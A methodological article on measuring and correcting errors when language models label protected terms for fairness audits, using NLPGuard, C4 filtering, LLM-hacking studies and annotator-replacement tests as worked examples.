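Low agreement between models can also be a useful warning. Goodall and colleagues tested seven models on descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. For six features, such as whether people danced or sang together, two human coders had an average kappa of 0.57, while the models' average agreement with each other was 0.23. The models' labels for these features were poor, with a best average F1 of 0.54. Agreement was low partly because one small model reported the features in almost every text, but a researcher with no human labels would still have had good reason to distrust the results.

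High agreement doesn't show that labels are correct, particularly when the concern is bias. All 19 models in Törnberg's dialect experiment rated African American English as less professional, so using several of them together would not have exposed the bias. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), two models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. If two models both tend to miss words for one group, comparing their labels will not reveal the words they both missed.

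A researcher can use all three checks to rank words for human review, starting with those whose labels differ between runs or models and those with unusually low confidence scores. Labels that pass every check can still be wrong, so someone also has to review a sample of them to estimate how many errors remain.

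## What do labelling errors do to a fairness result?

Labelling errors affect a fairness result twice if a researcher uses the labels both to change a classifier and to measure the change. Greco and colleagues did this with NLPGuard. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 93 (23%) of the toxicity classifier's 400 most influential words as protected, while the two experts marked 18% and 17%. The team then retrained the classifier without any sentence containing one of those 93 words, and the count fell by 60%, to 37. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels determined both which sentences were removed and the second count.

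Most research on how labelling errors affect later results looks at related tasks, such as grading answers or labelling political texts. The arithmetic is the same for protected terms, so NLPGuard's published totals can serve as a worked example.

### What changed after retraining

Greco and colleagues tried five ways of editing the training data. The last column shows how many protected terms on the new list were among the original 93.

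| Change to the training data | Protected terms in the new top 400 | Among the original 93 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 93 |
| Delete sentences that contain them | 37 | 16 |
| Delete the words | 40 | 21 |
| Replace them with more general words | 51 | 32 |
| Replace them with similar words | 56 | 36 |
| Add copies with similar words | 80 | 50 |

The 16 words in the second row are surprising because none of the classifier's training comments contained them. But the classifier was a version of BERT, so it had already learned something about these words from a large amount of general text. It probably treated them like similar words that were still in the comments. The "nurse" classifier also shows that deleting a word from the training data doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore it, because 18 of the original 43 protected terms stayed influential after the team deleted them from the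 biographies.

### One model in both roles

If GPT-3.5-Turbo misses a protected term, the term stays in the training data. The retrained classifier may still rely on it, and GPT-3.5-Turbo will probably miss it again in the second count. About 11 words were at risk of this by Expert 1's standard. When the team removes a false positive, a word that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly labelled as protected, the count falls even though the classifier's use of real protected terms hasn't changed. About 32 of the 93 words were false positives by the same standard.

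The published figures still show a real improvement. Of the original 93 words, 77 were missing from the second list of protected terms. Even if all 32 false positives were among those 77, the other 45 would be words that Expert 1 had also marked. So the classifier stopped relying heavily on at least about 45 real protected terms, assuming that GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled repeated words the same way both times. The size of the overall improvement is less certain, because 21 of the 37 words on the new list were not on the old one and no expert has checked them.

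Using one model in both roles also makes comparisons with other methods unfair. On the occupation classifiers, Greco and colleagues compared NLPGuard with a method from Attanasio and colleagues that spreads a classifier's attention over the whole sentence. Across all protected categories, NLPGuard left fewer protected terms for three occupations and the same number for "nurse". But GPT-3.5-Turbo counted those terms, and NLPGuard had used the same model's labels to choose which words to delete, while the other method had no access to them. NLPGuard may well be better, but this test would favour it even if it were not.

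*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a language model to check whether titles recommended by other models exist in a catalogue. It answers a similar objection by comparing the checking model with human labels and reporting that model's remaining errors. NLPGuard has human labels for the first list of 400 words but not for the second, so this defence covers only the "before" figure.

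### Correcting a measured share

If the model's error rates are known, a researcher can correct the share of words it labels as protected. The observed share has two parts, the protected terms that the model finds and the other words that it labels by mistake:

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

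Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect.

By Expert 1's labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of about 10%, both worked out from the published totals. For the original classifier, using unrounded rates:

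true share = (0.2325 − 0.098) / (0.847 − 0.098) ≈ 0.18

The corrected share is 18%, or 72 of the 400 words, which matches the number Expert 1 marked. They must match because the error rates come from the same 400 words, so the match doesn't test the correction. A labeller with these error rates would count 93 protected terms when only 72 are real.

With these rates, the formula also shows that the model's count is too high whenever fewer than about 39% of the words are protected, because false positives then outnumber missed protected terms. Few word lists contain that many protected terms, so uncorrected counts from a model like this will usually be too high.

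For the retrained classifier, the formula gives a true share just below zero. Its 37 words are 9.25% of the new list, slightly less than the false positive rate of 9.8%, which would produce about 39 false positives even if the list contained no protected terms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero when it applies the same correction to GPT-5.4's judgements about whether pairs of items from scientific reviews are similar.

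The corrected estimate is imprecise. Taken literally, it means that NLPGuard removed all of the classifier's heavy reliance on protected terms, rather than the 60% that the team reported. With the interval formula that Lee and colleagues recommend, though, the true number could be from 0 to about 21. Corrections are even less reliable when the error rates are based on few human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one false positive rate came from only three labels, and three of the four shares corrected with it fell below zero.

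### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the model has the same error rates on the new list as on the old one. Lee and colleagues consider this reasonable when the model and prompt stay the same, even if the share of positive cases changes. NLPGuard used the same model and prompt throughout, yet its results show that the assumption can fail.

Greco and colleagues ran the toxicity classifier on 439,163 reviews of American companies by their employees. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 76 of the 400 most influential words as protected. After the team removed sentences containing those words from the Wikipedia training data, the count fell to 16, a 79% drop and the paper's best result. But if GPT-3.5-Turbo still had a false positive rate of 10%, it should have wrongly labelled about 39 words as protected after the removal. Even if all 16 labels were wrong, the rate can't have been much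 above 4% here.

The published dictionary shows the same problem on a larger scale. It labels 540 of its 15,000 words as protected, but a false positive rate of 10% would produce over 1,400 false protected labels. The exact rate matters a lot to anyone who reuses the dictionary, because at 1% about 145 of the 540 labels would be wrong, or roughly a quarter, and at 2% more than half would be.

Retraining alone probably changes the labelling error rates. The team removed every word that GPT-3.5-Turbo had labelled as protected, including the false positives, so the next list should contain fewer words of the kind it wrongly labels as protected. The protected terms it missed stayed in the training data, so they probably make up a larger share of the remaining protected terms. The false positive rate and recall would then both fall.

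Suppose instead that the model's precision stayed at 66%, so that about 24 of the 37 words are real protected terms, and that the classifier still relies on all 11 terms the model missed. The true number of protected terms would then be 35, about half of Expert 1's original 72. The improvement could therefore be close to complete or smaller than the reported 60%, and the published data aren't enough to tell which.

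*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison between them much less accurate. In the study, two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval (49 to 19 points behind) narrow enough to make the wrong result look convincing.

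This happened because Mistral Large graded Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's. The formula also divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. That difference was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so small mistakes in the error rates led to very large mistakes in the result. For GPT-3.5-Turbo and Expert 1 the difference is 0.75, so the formula would magnify a mistake by only about a third. But comparing a classifier before and after retraining is the same kind of comparison as Fiedler's, and it needs error rates for both word lists.

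### What a false positive costs

A false positive can remove harmless words, and sometimes whole texts, from the training data. In NLPGuard, deleting sentences removed about 6,000 of 159,571 training comments, but the classifier's F1, averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments, barely changed (0.815 to 0.816). Deleting only the words raised it to 0.828. Losing any useful insults among the false positives therefore can't have mattered much to overall accuracy.

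An average can hide damage to a small group. If most of the deleted comments that mention deaf people were harmless, the classifier loses examples of how people ordinarily write about deafness. Greco and colleagues measured fairness by counting protected terms and didn't report error rates for comments about different groups, so their results don't show whether this happened.

An older case shows what deletion can do to text by and about minorities. C4 is a large collection of English web pages for training language models. Its creators removed every page that contained a word from a list originally made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex" and several slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined what the filter had removed. The table shows the share of pages removed, grouped by their most likely variety of English, as estimated by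 a statistical model.

| Most likely variety of English | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. In a larger sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% were in largely sexual groups of pages. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

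African American English accounts for 0.07% of pages in C4, and the published figures imply that it made up only about 0.1% before filtering, so the blocklist filter isn't the main reason it is so rare. The variety labels are also uncertain, because the model that assigned them was trained on tweets. But the filter still does real damage by removing two fifths of an already small group's pages, and the researchers advise against using such lists on web text.

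C4's filter was a fixed list of offensive words, so this is evidence of the effects of deletion, not of how well models label protected terms. Deleting every page that contained a protected term could do more harm than C4's filter, because nearly all pages about a minority name it somewhere. Deleting only the terms would keep the rest of each page, but readers could no longer tell whom it was about.

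### What a miss costs

A missed term leaves the bias in place and also hides it. A person who reads the list of protected terms can remove a false positive, but a missed term is among the 307 words that GPT-3.5-Turbo left unlabelled, and nobody has a reason to check those words if the result seems good.

Misses are most harmful when they affect one group more than others. Suppose a classifier relies on 20 terms for religions and 20 for disabilities, and the labelling model finds 19 of the religious terms (95%) but only 12 of the disability terms (60%). The developer deletes the terms the model found. Even if the deletion works perfectly, the retrained classifier still relies on 1 religious term and 8 disability terms. A second count by the same model would find no religious or disability terms, and the developer would report that the classifier treats both attributes equally well.

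Whether false positives or misses are worse depends on how the labels are used. False positives do fairly little harm when a developer deletes single words from a large dataset, so it makes sense to aim for high recall, but they can do much more harm when the developer deletes whole pages. In a published count, the two kinds of error can offset each other. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the checking model made 8 false positives and 16 misses, but its total was off by only 4 percentage points. Those labels are good enough for reporting a total, but not for deciding which words to delete.

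Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, advise researchers to decide before they start how closely the model's labels must agree with human labels for the planned analysis. A kappa of 0.67, for example, may be good enough for one purpose but too low for another.

### "LLM hacking"

Fairness research often compares groups, and a comparison can be wrong even when most of the labels are right. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in social science. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result, even by accident, from a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings.

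The team collected 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels, including one that asks which group a hateful message targets. They had 18 models label the texts, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one set of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if using the model's labels instead of the human ones changed whether the difference was significant or reversed its direction.

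The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about 50%. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences in the human labels. When they correctly detected a difference, its estimated size was still wrong by 40% on average.

High accuracy didn't prevent wrong conclusions. On one essay task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Tasks on which human labellers agreed closely were no safer than others. The choice of prompt style explained very little of the overall risk, but a dishonest researcher could exploit it. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference.

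The 31% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. It counts a p-value of 0.04 from the human labels and 0.06 from the model's labels as a wrong conclusion, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common close to the 0.05 threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would very likely do better.

GPT-4o's labels produced false differences in 26% of cases, compared with only 8% for labels assigned completely at random. Random mistakes mostly make sets of texts look more alike, so GPT-4o must have made more mistakes, or different ones, in some sets than in others.

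Labelling errors could also distort an audit of protected terms. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 43 of the top 400 words for "nurse" as protected terms, and 18 for "attorney", which suggests that the nurse classifier relies on such terms more. But biographies of nurses probably contain more words such as "paediatric" and "maternity", which describe the work and not the person's own group. If GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled those words as age and pregnancy terms, part of the gap would come from the labelling. The published results don't show whether it labelled them that way.

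### Combining human and model labels

A researcher can remove this kind of bias by checking a random sample of the labels by hand. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents one version of this method, called design-based supervised learning. It requires only accurate human labels and a sample in which every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. The model's error rates can change or differ between groups.

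A simplified version works like this for the 15,000-word dictionary:

1. The model labels all 15,000 words and marks 540 as protected.
2. A person labels 300 words chosen at random, so each word has a 2% chance of selection.
3. Each error in the sample stands for 50 words, because 1 / 0.02 = 50.
4. Suppose the person finds 5 false positives and 1 miss. The corrected total is 540 − (5 × 50) + (1 × 50) = 340.

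The full method also trains a small statistical model to predict the human labels from the language model's labels and any other useful information, then uses the sampled errors to correct those predictions. The method can correct comparisons between groups too, such as whether protected terms are more common in one newspaper than in another. The main weakness of a small sample is that a single error can change the estimate a lot. In the example, finding one more miss would raise the total by 50.

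Egami and colleagues simulated labels that were 90% accurate and found that a 95% confidence interval calculated from them without correction contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then estimated how common various labels were in real datasets, using 100 human labels for each. On a toxicity dataset, the estimate based on a language model's labels alone was wrong by 34.8 percentage points on average. With the correction, the average bias was 0.0.

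However, the 100 human labels alone also had a bias of 0.0. Adding the model's labels reduced the typical error on toxicity only from 5.0 points to 4.9, because the model was right just 57% of the time. On misinformation, where it was right 78% of the time, the typical error fell from 5.0 to 4.3, about as much as it would with 35 more human labels.

Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one that selects more of the texts the model is likely to mislabel. Both greatly reduced false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and model labels without a correction did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. Egami and colleagues found the combined method at least as precise as human labels alone in most of their tests, so the two teams disagree about how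 much the model's labels add. They agree that uncorrected model labels are unsafe for this kind of comparison and that the result depends mostly on the human sample.

Human labels can also give a more precise estimate of the share on their own than when they are used to correct a model with the 1978 formula. Lee and colleagues calculate when each approach is more precise. With GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rates and a true share of 18%, the direct estimate from human labels is slightly more precise, even if the model labels an unlimited number of words. With a more accurate model, the corrected estimate would be more precise.

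None of these methods can correct a list that doesn't exist yet. Design-based supervised learning needs all the items to be available when the researcher draws the sample, and the retrained classifier's 400 words appear only after retraining. That list is short, though, and NLPGuard's two experts had already labelled one of the same length. They could have labelled the second list too, which would have replaced the model's count of 37 with a human count that needed no correction.

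## How should people check the labels before they are used?

People should label a sample of the words without seeing the model's answers, then compare the two sets of labels. The sample should include both words the model labelled as protected, to find false positives, and words it did not, to find missed terms. Nobody appears to have tested a complete checking procedure on protected terms. The best available procedure combines general guides to model labelling with lessons from NLPGuard and similar systems.

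### Write the codebook first

A codebook defines what counts as an error. Without one, a person who rejects "headscarf" and a model that accepts it may be using different definitions.

Fang and colleagues recommend a codebook that is clear, complete and easy to follow. Their example scores how specific a student's study goal is, with a definition and a sample answer for each score. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0, while a goal that names the day and the five articles to read gets 2. In a pilot, four people with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85 on this task. Fang and colleagues treat human agreement as a rough upper limit for the model, since a model is unlikely to apply a rule consistently if trained people can't.

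A codebook for protected terms needs to name the legal or company list it follows, and it needs a rule for each kind of word that has caused trouble. These rules would cover most of them:

| Kind of word | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Names a group | "deaf" | Label the attribute |
| Names more than one attribute | "Latina" | Label all that apply |
| Hints at a group | "headscarf" | Use a separate "proxy" label |
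| Has several senses | "black" | Label it "depends on context", then label each sentence |
| Slur | the n-word | Label the group, and record hostility separately |
| Dialect word | "finna" | Use a separate "dialect" label |

The people and the model should work from the same rules, which NLPGuard's crowdworkers and model did not.

It helps to have two people try the codebook on about 50 words, discuss the ones they labelled differently and rewrite the unclear rules. Those 50 words should then stay out of the final test. So should any word that appears as an example in the prompt, because a model that was given the answer will look more accurate than it is.

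### Hide the model's answers from the checkers

People tend to accept a label they are shown. Asking someone to look at each word with the model's label and say whether the label is right is therefore a bad way to measure accuracy, though it is the quickest way to check a list.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how GPT-4's suggestions affect human labelling in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccination in New York, using 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

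| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Suggested themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

GPT-4's labels stayed the same, and its score rose because the human labels moved towards them. The number of quotations labelled with one theme, that people based their decision on data, rose from 4 to 19, which was enough to change a conclusion about why people got vaccinated. Telling the workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift.

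The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took about 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the second group also had to rate the suggestions. That group reported feeling more confident, though.

Some of the drift could be improvement, if GPT-4 identified themes that the workers had missed. The experiment can't rule this out, because its only correct answers are the crowd's own. But even a helpful suggestion spoils the measurement, because a person who has seen the model's label can no longer provide an independent one. Showing the same suggestions to several checkers also makes them agree more with each other, as the second row of the table shows, so a high kappa between them is no longer evidence of reliable labels.

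Schroeder and colleagues deliberately used an ambiguous task and did not test experts. Drift would probably be small for "deaf" and larger for "headscarf" or "cosmopolitan", where an independent opinion matters most.

Reviewers are still commonly shown the model's labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion labels, two people reviewed 40 passages alongside a model's labels, and agreement was 70% to 80%. The team then tried hiding the labels, but went back to showing them for another 160 passages. Agreement measured with the labels visible is likely to be too high. To save time, Fang and colleagues also let a strong model draft the reference labels for a person to verify. Given the results from New York, that seems unwise for labels meant to test a model, though it may be fine for preparing extra examples.

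The model's answers can be useful after people have made their own judgements. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about the speaker, labellers saw the model's output only after making their first judgement, and an expert then settled the disagreements. The model identified some things people had missed, such as an Italian sentence complaining that a dish didn't look vegetarian. The labellers' first judgements can also still serve as an independent test.

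Even if the labels are hidden, a checker who gets a file of only accepted words knows how the model labeled each one. Shuffling accepted and rejected words together mostly solves this problem.

### Sample accepted and rejected words separately

NLPGuard's published dictionary contains about 15,000 words, of which the model labelled 540 as protected. A random sample of 300 words from the whole dictionary would include only about 11 of the 540, far too few to estimate how many were labelled correctly. It makes more sense to check all 540, which is feasible, and to draw a separate random sample from the roughly 14,460 words that the model rejected.

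Checking the accepted words gives the precision directly. If the checkers confirm 430 of the 540, precision is 80%, with no sampling error.

Recall is harder to establish. If checkers read 300 rejected words and find no protected terms, the model may still have missed some among the words they didn't read. If a share p of all the rejected words are protected, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, finding none is still just compatible with about 1% of the rejected words being protected.

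If a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". For a sample of 300 rejected words, that is 1%, or about 145 of the 14,460 rejected words. Even if all 540 accepted words are right, recall could be as low as 540 / (540 + 145), or 79%.

A larger sample narrows the range:

| Rejected words checked, none protected | Missed terms there could still be | Lowest plausible recall |
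|---|---|---|
| 300 | 145 | 79% |
| 750 | 58 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 29 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 14 | 97% |

These figures assume that every accepted word is correct. If only 430 are, the figure in the first row falls to 75%, because the 145 possible misses are then a larger share of all the protected terms.

Finding even one missed term in a sample of 300 rejected words suggests about 48 misses in the full set, because each sampled word represents about 48 rejected words. The plausible maximum rises to about 230 misses, so recall could be as low as 70%. Measuring rare errors requires checking many words, and a researcher who can check only 300 should report the range instead of writing that the checkers found no misses.

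At 15 seconds a word, each checker would need about three and a half hours to check the 540 accepted words and 300 rejected ones. Increasing the number of rejected words to 1,500 would bring the total to about eight and a half hours.

### Add slurs, dialect words and rare categories

A random sample of rejected words consists mostly of ordinary words such as "table" and "quickly". If the model has missed 20 terms for disabled people, a random sample of 300 rejected words has only about a one in three chance of including any of them. The checkers would usually see nothing wrong, even though the list covered disabled people poorly.

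People should also check words that the model is likely to have rejected by mistake. A researcher can find these by searching the rejected words for entries in published glossaries of slurs, ethnic groups, religions and disabilities, and for spellings common in African American English (AAE). Words whose labels changed between runs or models are also worth checking. If there are only a couple of hundred such words, the checkers can read them all.

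These extra words need to be handled separately in the calculations because they were chosen for being suspicious. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, used this kind of sample. One type of response was rare, so the team included more cases from across the range of a model's scores for it. Two clinically trained labellers judged them without seeing the model's ratings. The team notes that such a sample can be used to test agreement, but not to estimate how common the rare type is.

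For a word list, checkers can still combine the two samples into one estimate of missed terms. Suppose they read all 200 suspicious rejected words and find 12 protected terms, then read a random 300 of the other 14,260 and find 1. The 12 count once each because the checkers read every suspicious word. The 1 counts as about 48 because they read only about one in 48 of the other words. The estimate is therefore about 60 missed terms. Treating the results as 13 misses in 500 words would wrongly give about 376.

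The report should give results by category as well as overall. An overall precision of 80% could mean 95% for religion and 40% for pregnancy. Some categories will have very few words, so the report should also include the counts. Getting 8 right out of 10 could more easily be luck than getting 80 right out of 100. Checkers also need to record which category they chose, so that the test covers the categories as well as the yes/no labels.

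Recall by category is the hardest figure to measure, because each category has so few missed terms to find. A practical substitute is to take 30 or 40 known terms for each category from a glossary that didn't supply the prompt's examples, and measure the share that the model accepts. This share isn't the recall on real text, because glossaries have a different mix of common and obscure words. But if it is much lower for one category than for the others, that is a clear warning that the model may be missing more terms in that category.

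Refusals need their own column, because they can depend heavily on the material. In tests by Törnberg, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered every question in the dialect experiment but only 69.6% in a larger experiment with names, where safety filters blocked some questions about negative traits. With protected terms, refusals would probably cluster on slurs. If a model refused 15 of 40 slurs and accepted 23, its recall on slurs would be 58% with refusals counted as misses and 92% with them left out, and readers need both figures.

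### Use matched pairs to test for bias between groups

Törnberg warns that the standard check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal bias against particular groups, partly because the effects are small. In his experiment with names, 18 of 19 models were more likely to call a person aggressive if the person's name was associated with Black Americans, but the average difference was only 1.2 percentage points. A sample of 300 texts could not detect that, and even a difference several times greater would take an unusually large sample to detect. A small sample may also contain only a handful of texts about each group, all on different subjects. And if the human labellers have the same prejudice as the model, their labels will match the model's.

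Matched pairs, like the standard and AAE versions in the dialect experiment, avoid these problems. The two texts in a pair differ only in the feature being tested, so checkers just have to decide that both should get the same label, not which label is correct.

In the experiment with names, Törnberg wrote 211 short biographical texts with a gap for a first name, and filled the gap from lists of 20 male and 20 female names for each of five ethnic groups. Each comparison paired a white name with a minority name of the same gender. He averaged the differences within pairs and corrected for the many false alarms that testing almost 3,000 combinations of model, question and group would produce. The experiment used about four million answers, enough to detect differences of one or two points.

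The same design would work for protected terms on a much smaller scale, because the errors that matter for a word list are larger. Three kinds of pair would be useful:

- The same sentence with the group changed, such as "a black colleague" and "a white colleague". The model should label both words as race.
- The same sentence in standard English and AAE, such as "my sister is working late" and "my sister be working late". The label for "sister" shouldn't change.
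- The same word for different targets, such as "Jewish investors" and "Chinese investors". Whatever the codebook's rule for companies and people, it should apply to both.

Only the pairs where the model gives different answers can show bias. Suppose a researcher tests 100 pairs of sentences, and the model finds the protected term in both versions in 86 pairs, only in the standard English version in 12, and only in the AAE version in 2. If dialect made no difference, the 14 pairs with different answers should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Even this small test therefore gives decent evidence of a problem.

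A pair can differ in more ways than the researcher intended. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) controls for this well in a test of whether fame affects a model's judgement of business models. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the business model. They also ran a version with an unknown name, because any extra sentence might change the answers. The names had an effect of 12 to 13 percentage points. A dialect test needs a similar control for casual style.

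Pairs also have to sound natural. Fluent speakers should write or at least approve the AAE versions, since a sentence that no speaker would use tests how the model handles odd English rather than AAE. Matched pairs can't reveal errors that affect both versions equally, such as missing "black" as often as "white", so this test can only supplement the human-labelled sample.

### Choose checkers who know the law and the usage

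At least two people should label every sampled word independently. One person's labels can't show which words are open to dispute, and any misunderstanding they had of the codebook would affect the whole test.

Who should check the labels depends on what the labels are for. Someone who knows the Equality Act can apply its definitions correctly, but a member of the group concerned is more likely to recognise "skinfolk" or a recent insult. NLPGuard's experts had legal knowledge, which is probably the priority for a compliance audit. A list for moderating posts needs group members' knowledge at least as much. Most projects could use one or two people of each kind, with group members concentrating on the slurs, dialect words and coded terms for their own group.

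Neither kind of checker can give a single correct answer for every word. NLPGuard's two experts differed on 22 of 400 words even after agreeing on the rules, and people from the same community often disagree about reclaimed slurs. The record should therefore keep each person's label. A row for "headscarf" might show three people's labels ("religion", "proxy" and "none"), the final decision and a short reason for it. Anyone who reuses the list can then apply a stricter or looser standard and calculate how often the model's label matched at least one person's.

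A majority vote can also discard the best-informed label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that in hate speech labelling, often only one person, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises the offence. They suggest giving more weight to that person's labels, or to items that even one labeller flags. Setting the weights before seeing the results would prevent researchers from choosing weights that make the model look better.

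### Correct the list, then test it again

The checkers' decisions should be used to correct the list by removing false positives, adding missed terms and fixing categories. The 540 accepted words then need no further checks, because people have now checked every one.

The checkers have seen only a few of the rejected words. If they find several missed terms of the same type among them, such as words for older people, the codebook or prompt probably has a gap. The researcher should fix it and run the model again on all the words.

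Each new version of the prompt needs a new sample, because rewording it until it does well on the same 300 words produces a prompt tailored to those words. Fang and colleagues recommend trying several prompts, selecting the best one, and then evaluating it on labelled texts that were not used in either of the earlier stages. They also advise balancing the test set across categories and across any groups or periods that the study will compare.

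The published list should come with enough information for someone else to repeat or criticise the work:

- the exact model version, settings and date
- the full prompt and codebook
- the number of words accepted, rejected and refused
- how the samples were drawn, and each checker's labels
- the changes made after checking

The date matters because a company can change a hosted model without notice or withdraw it. An open model saved on the researcher's own computer is easier to rerun, but Fang and colleagues note that small differences in settings or software can still change some answers. Keeping the original output is the only sure way to show later what the model answered.

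### Can the model take a person's place?

Precision and recall describe a model's errors without settling whether it is good enough to use instead of another person. Calderon and colleagues propose a formal rule for that decision, called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three human labellers and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labelled. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one person.
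2. For each word, work out what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as the person left out. Whichever has the higher share wins the word, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of words that the model wins and the share that the person wins.
4. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε (epsilon).
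5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose two people label "headscarf" as religion, a third answers "None", and the model answers religion. When the third person is left out, the model wins because it matches both of the others. When either of the first two is left out, the model ties with that person because they gave the same answer.

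The allowance exists because a model costs less than a person, so a slightly worse result may be acceptable. The suggested values are 0.2 when the labellers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In experiments with six models on ten datasets, at least one model passed on nine of the datasets with some form of prompt. But results varied between questions within a single project. On a set of ten questions about support for LGBTQ teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but every model failed on four of the others. A researcher labelling protected terms should therefore run the test separately for each category that has enough words.

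The test has a serious weakness when most words have the same label, because a program that never finds a protected term can pass it. NLPGuard's totals show how a program that labels all 400 words "not protected" would do. There are only two experts, one fewer than recommended, but the calculation still works. With Expert 2 left out, Expert 1's labels are the reference. Expert 2 matches the reference and the program doesn't on the 58 words that both experts marked as protected, while the reverse is true on the 8 that only Expert 2 marked. The difference is 50 words, or 12.5 percentage points in Expert 2's favor. With Expert 1 left out, the difference is 11 points in Expert 1's favor. Both differences are within the 20-point allowance for experts, so the program would pass.

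Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a correction that gives more weight to words with the rarer label, so that protected and unprotected words count equally. With that correction, the useless program trails the experts by about 39 and 42 points and fails, while GPT-3.5-Turbo trails them by about 2 and 10 points and passes. Tests on protected terms should use the weighted version, because only 3.6% of the words in the full dictionary are labelled "protected".

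Weak human labellers can also give a model a misleading pass, because a confused group is easier to match than a careful one. Researchers should therefore publish how well the labellers agreed with each other and choose a smaller allowance if agreement was poor.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the requirement that the same people label every item, which suits projects where each community member labels only the words they know. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much disagreement grows. By default, the model passes if the increase is no more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough, though yes/no labels need more.

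One study tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations passed, and no model passed on a well-known hate speech dataset. None of the tasks was labelling protected terms, but the results are a good reason to test a model on each task instead of relying on its general reputation.

A model can also pass the test overall but fail it for one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of labellers. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx labellers.

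They advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because below about 0.1 even random answers can pass. That rules out questions such as whether a post reclaims the n-word, on which labellers agreed no more than chance would predict. This kind of test also cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human labellers. If none of them knows what a coded term means, a model that also misses the meaning will look like a suitable replacement.

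### How much checking is enough?

Using a model isn't always worth the effort. Labelling 400 words by hand at 15 seconds each takes under two hours, less than it takes to write a prompt and test it properly. Fang and colleagues make the same point about small projects in general.

A light check is reasonable for an exploratory list, meant to show what kinds of words a classifier relies on before a proper study. One person can read the accepted words, delete the obvious mistakes and skim about a hundred rejected ones. It doesn't matter much if that person sees the model's labels, as long as nobody later presents the result as a measure of accuracy.

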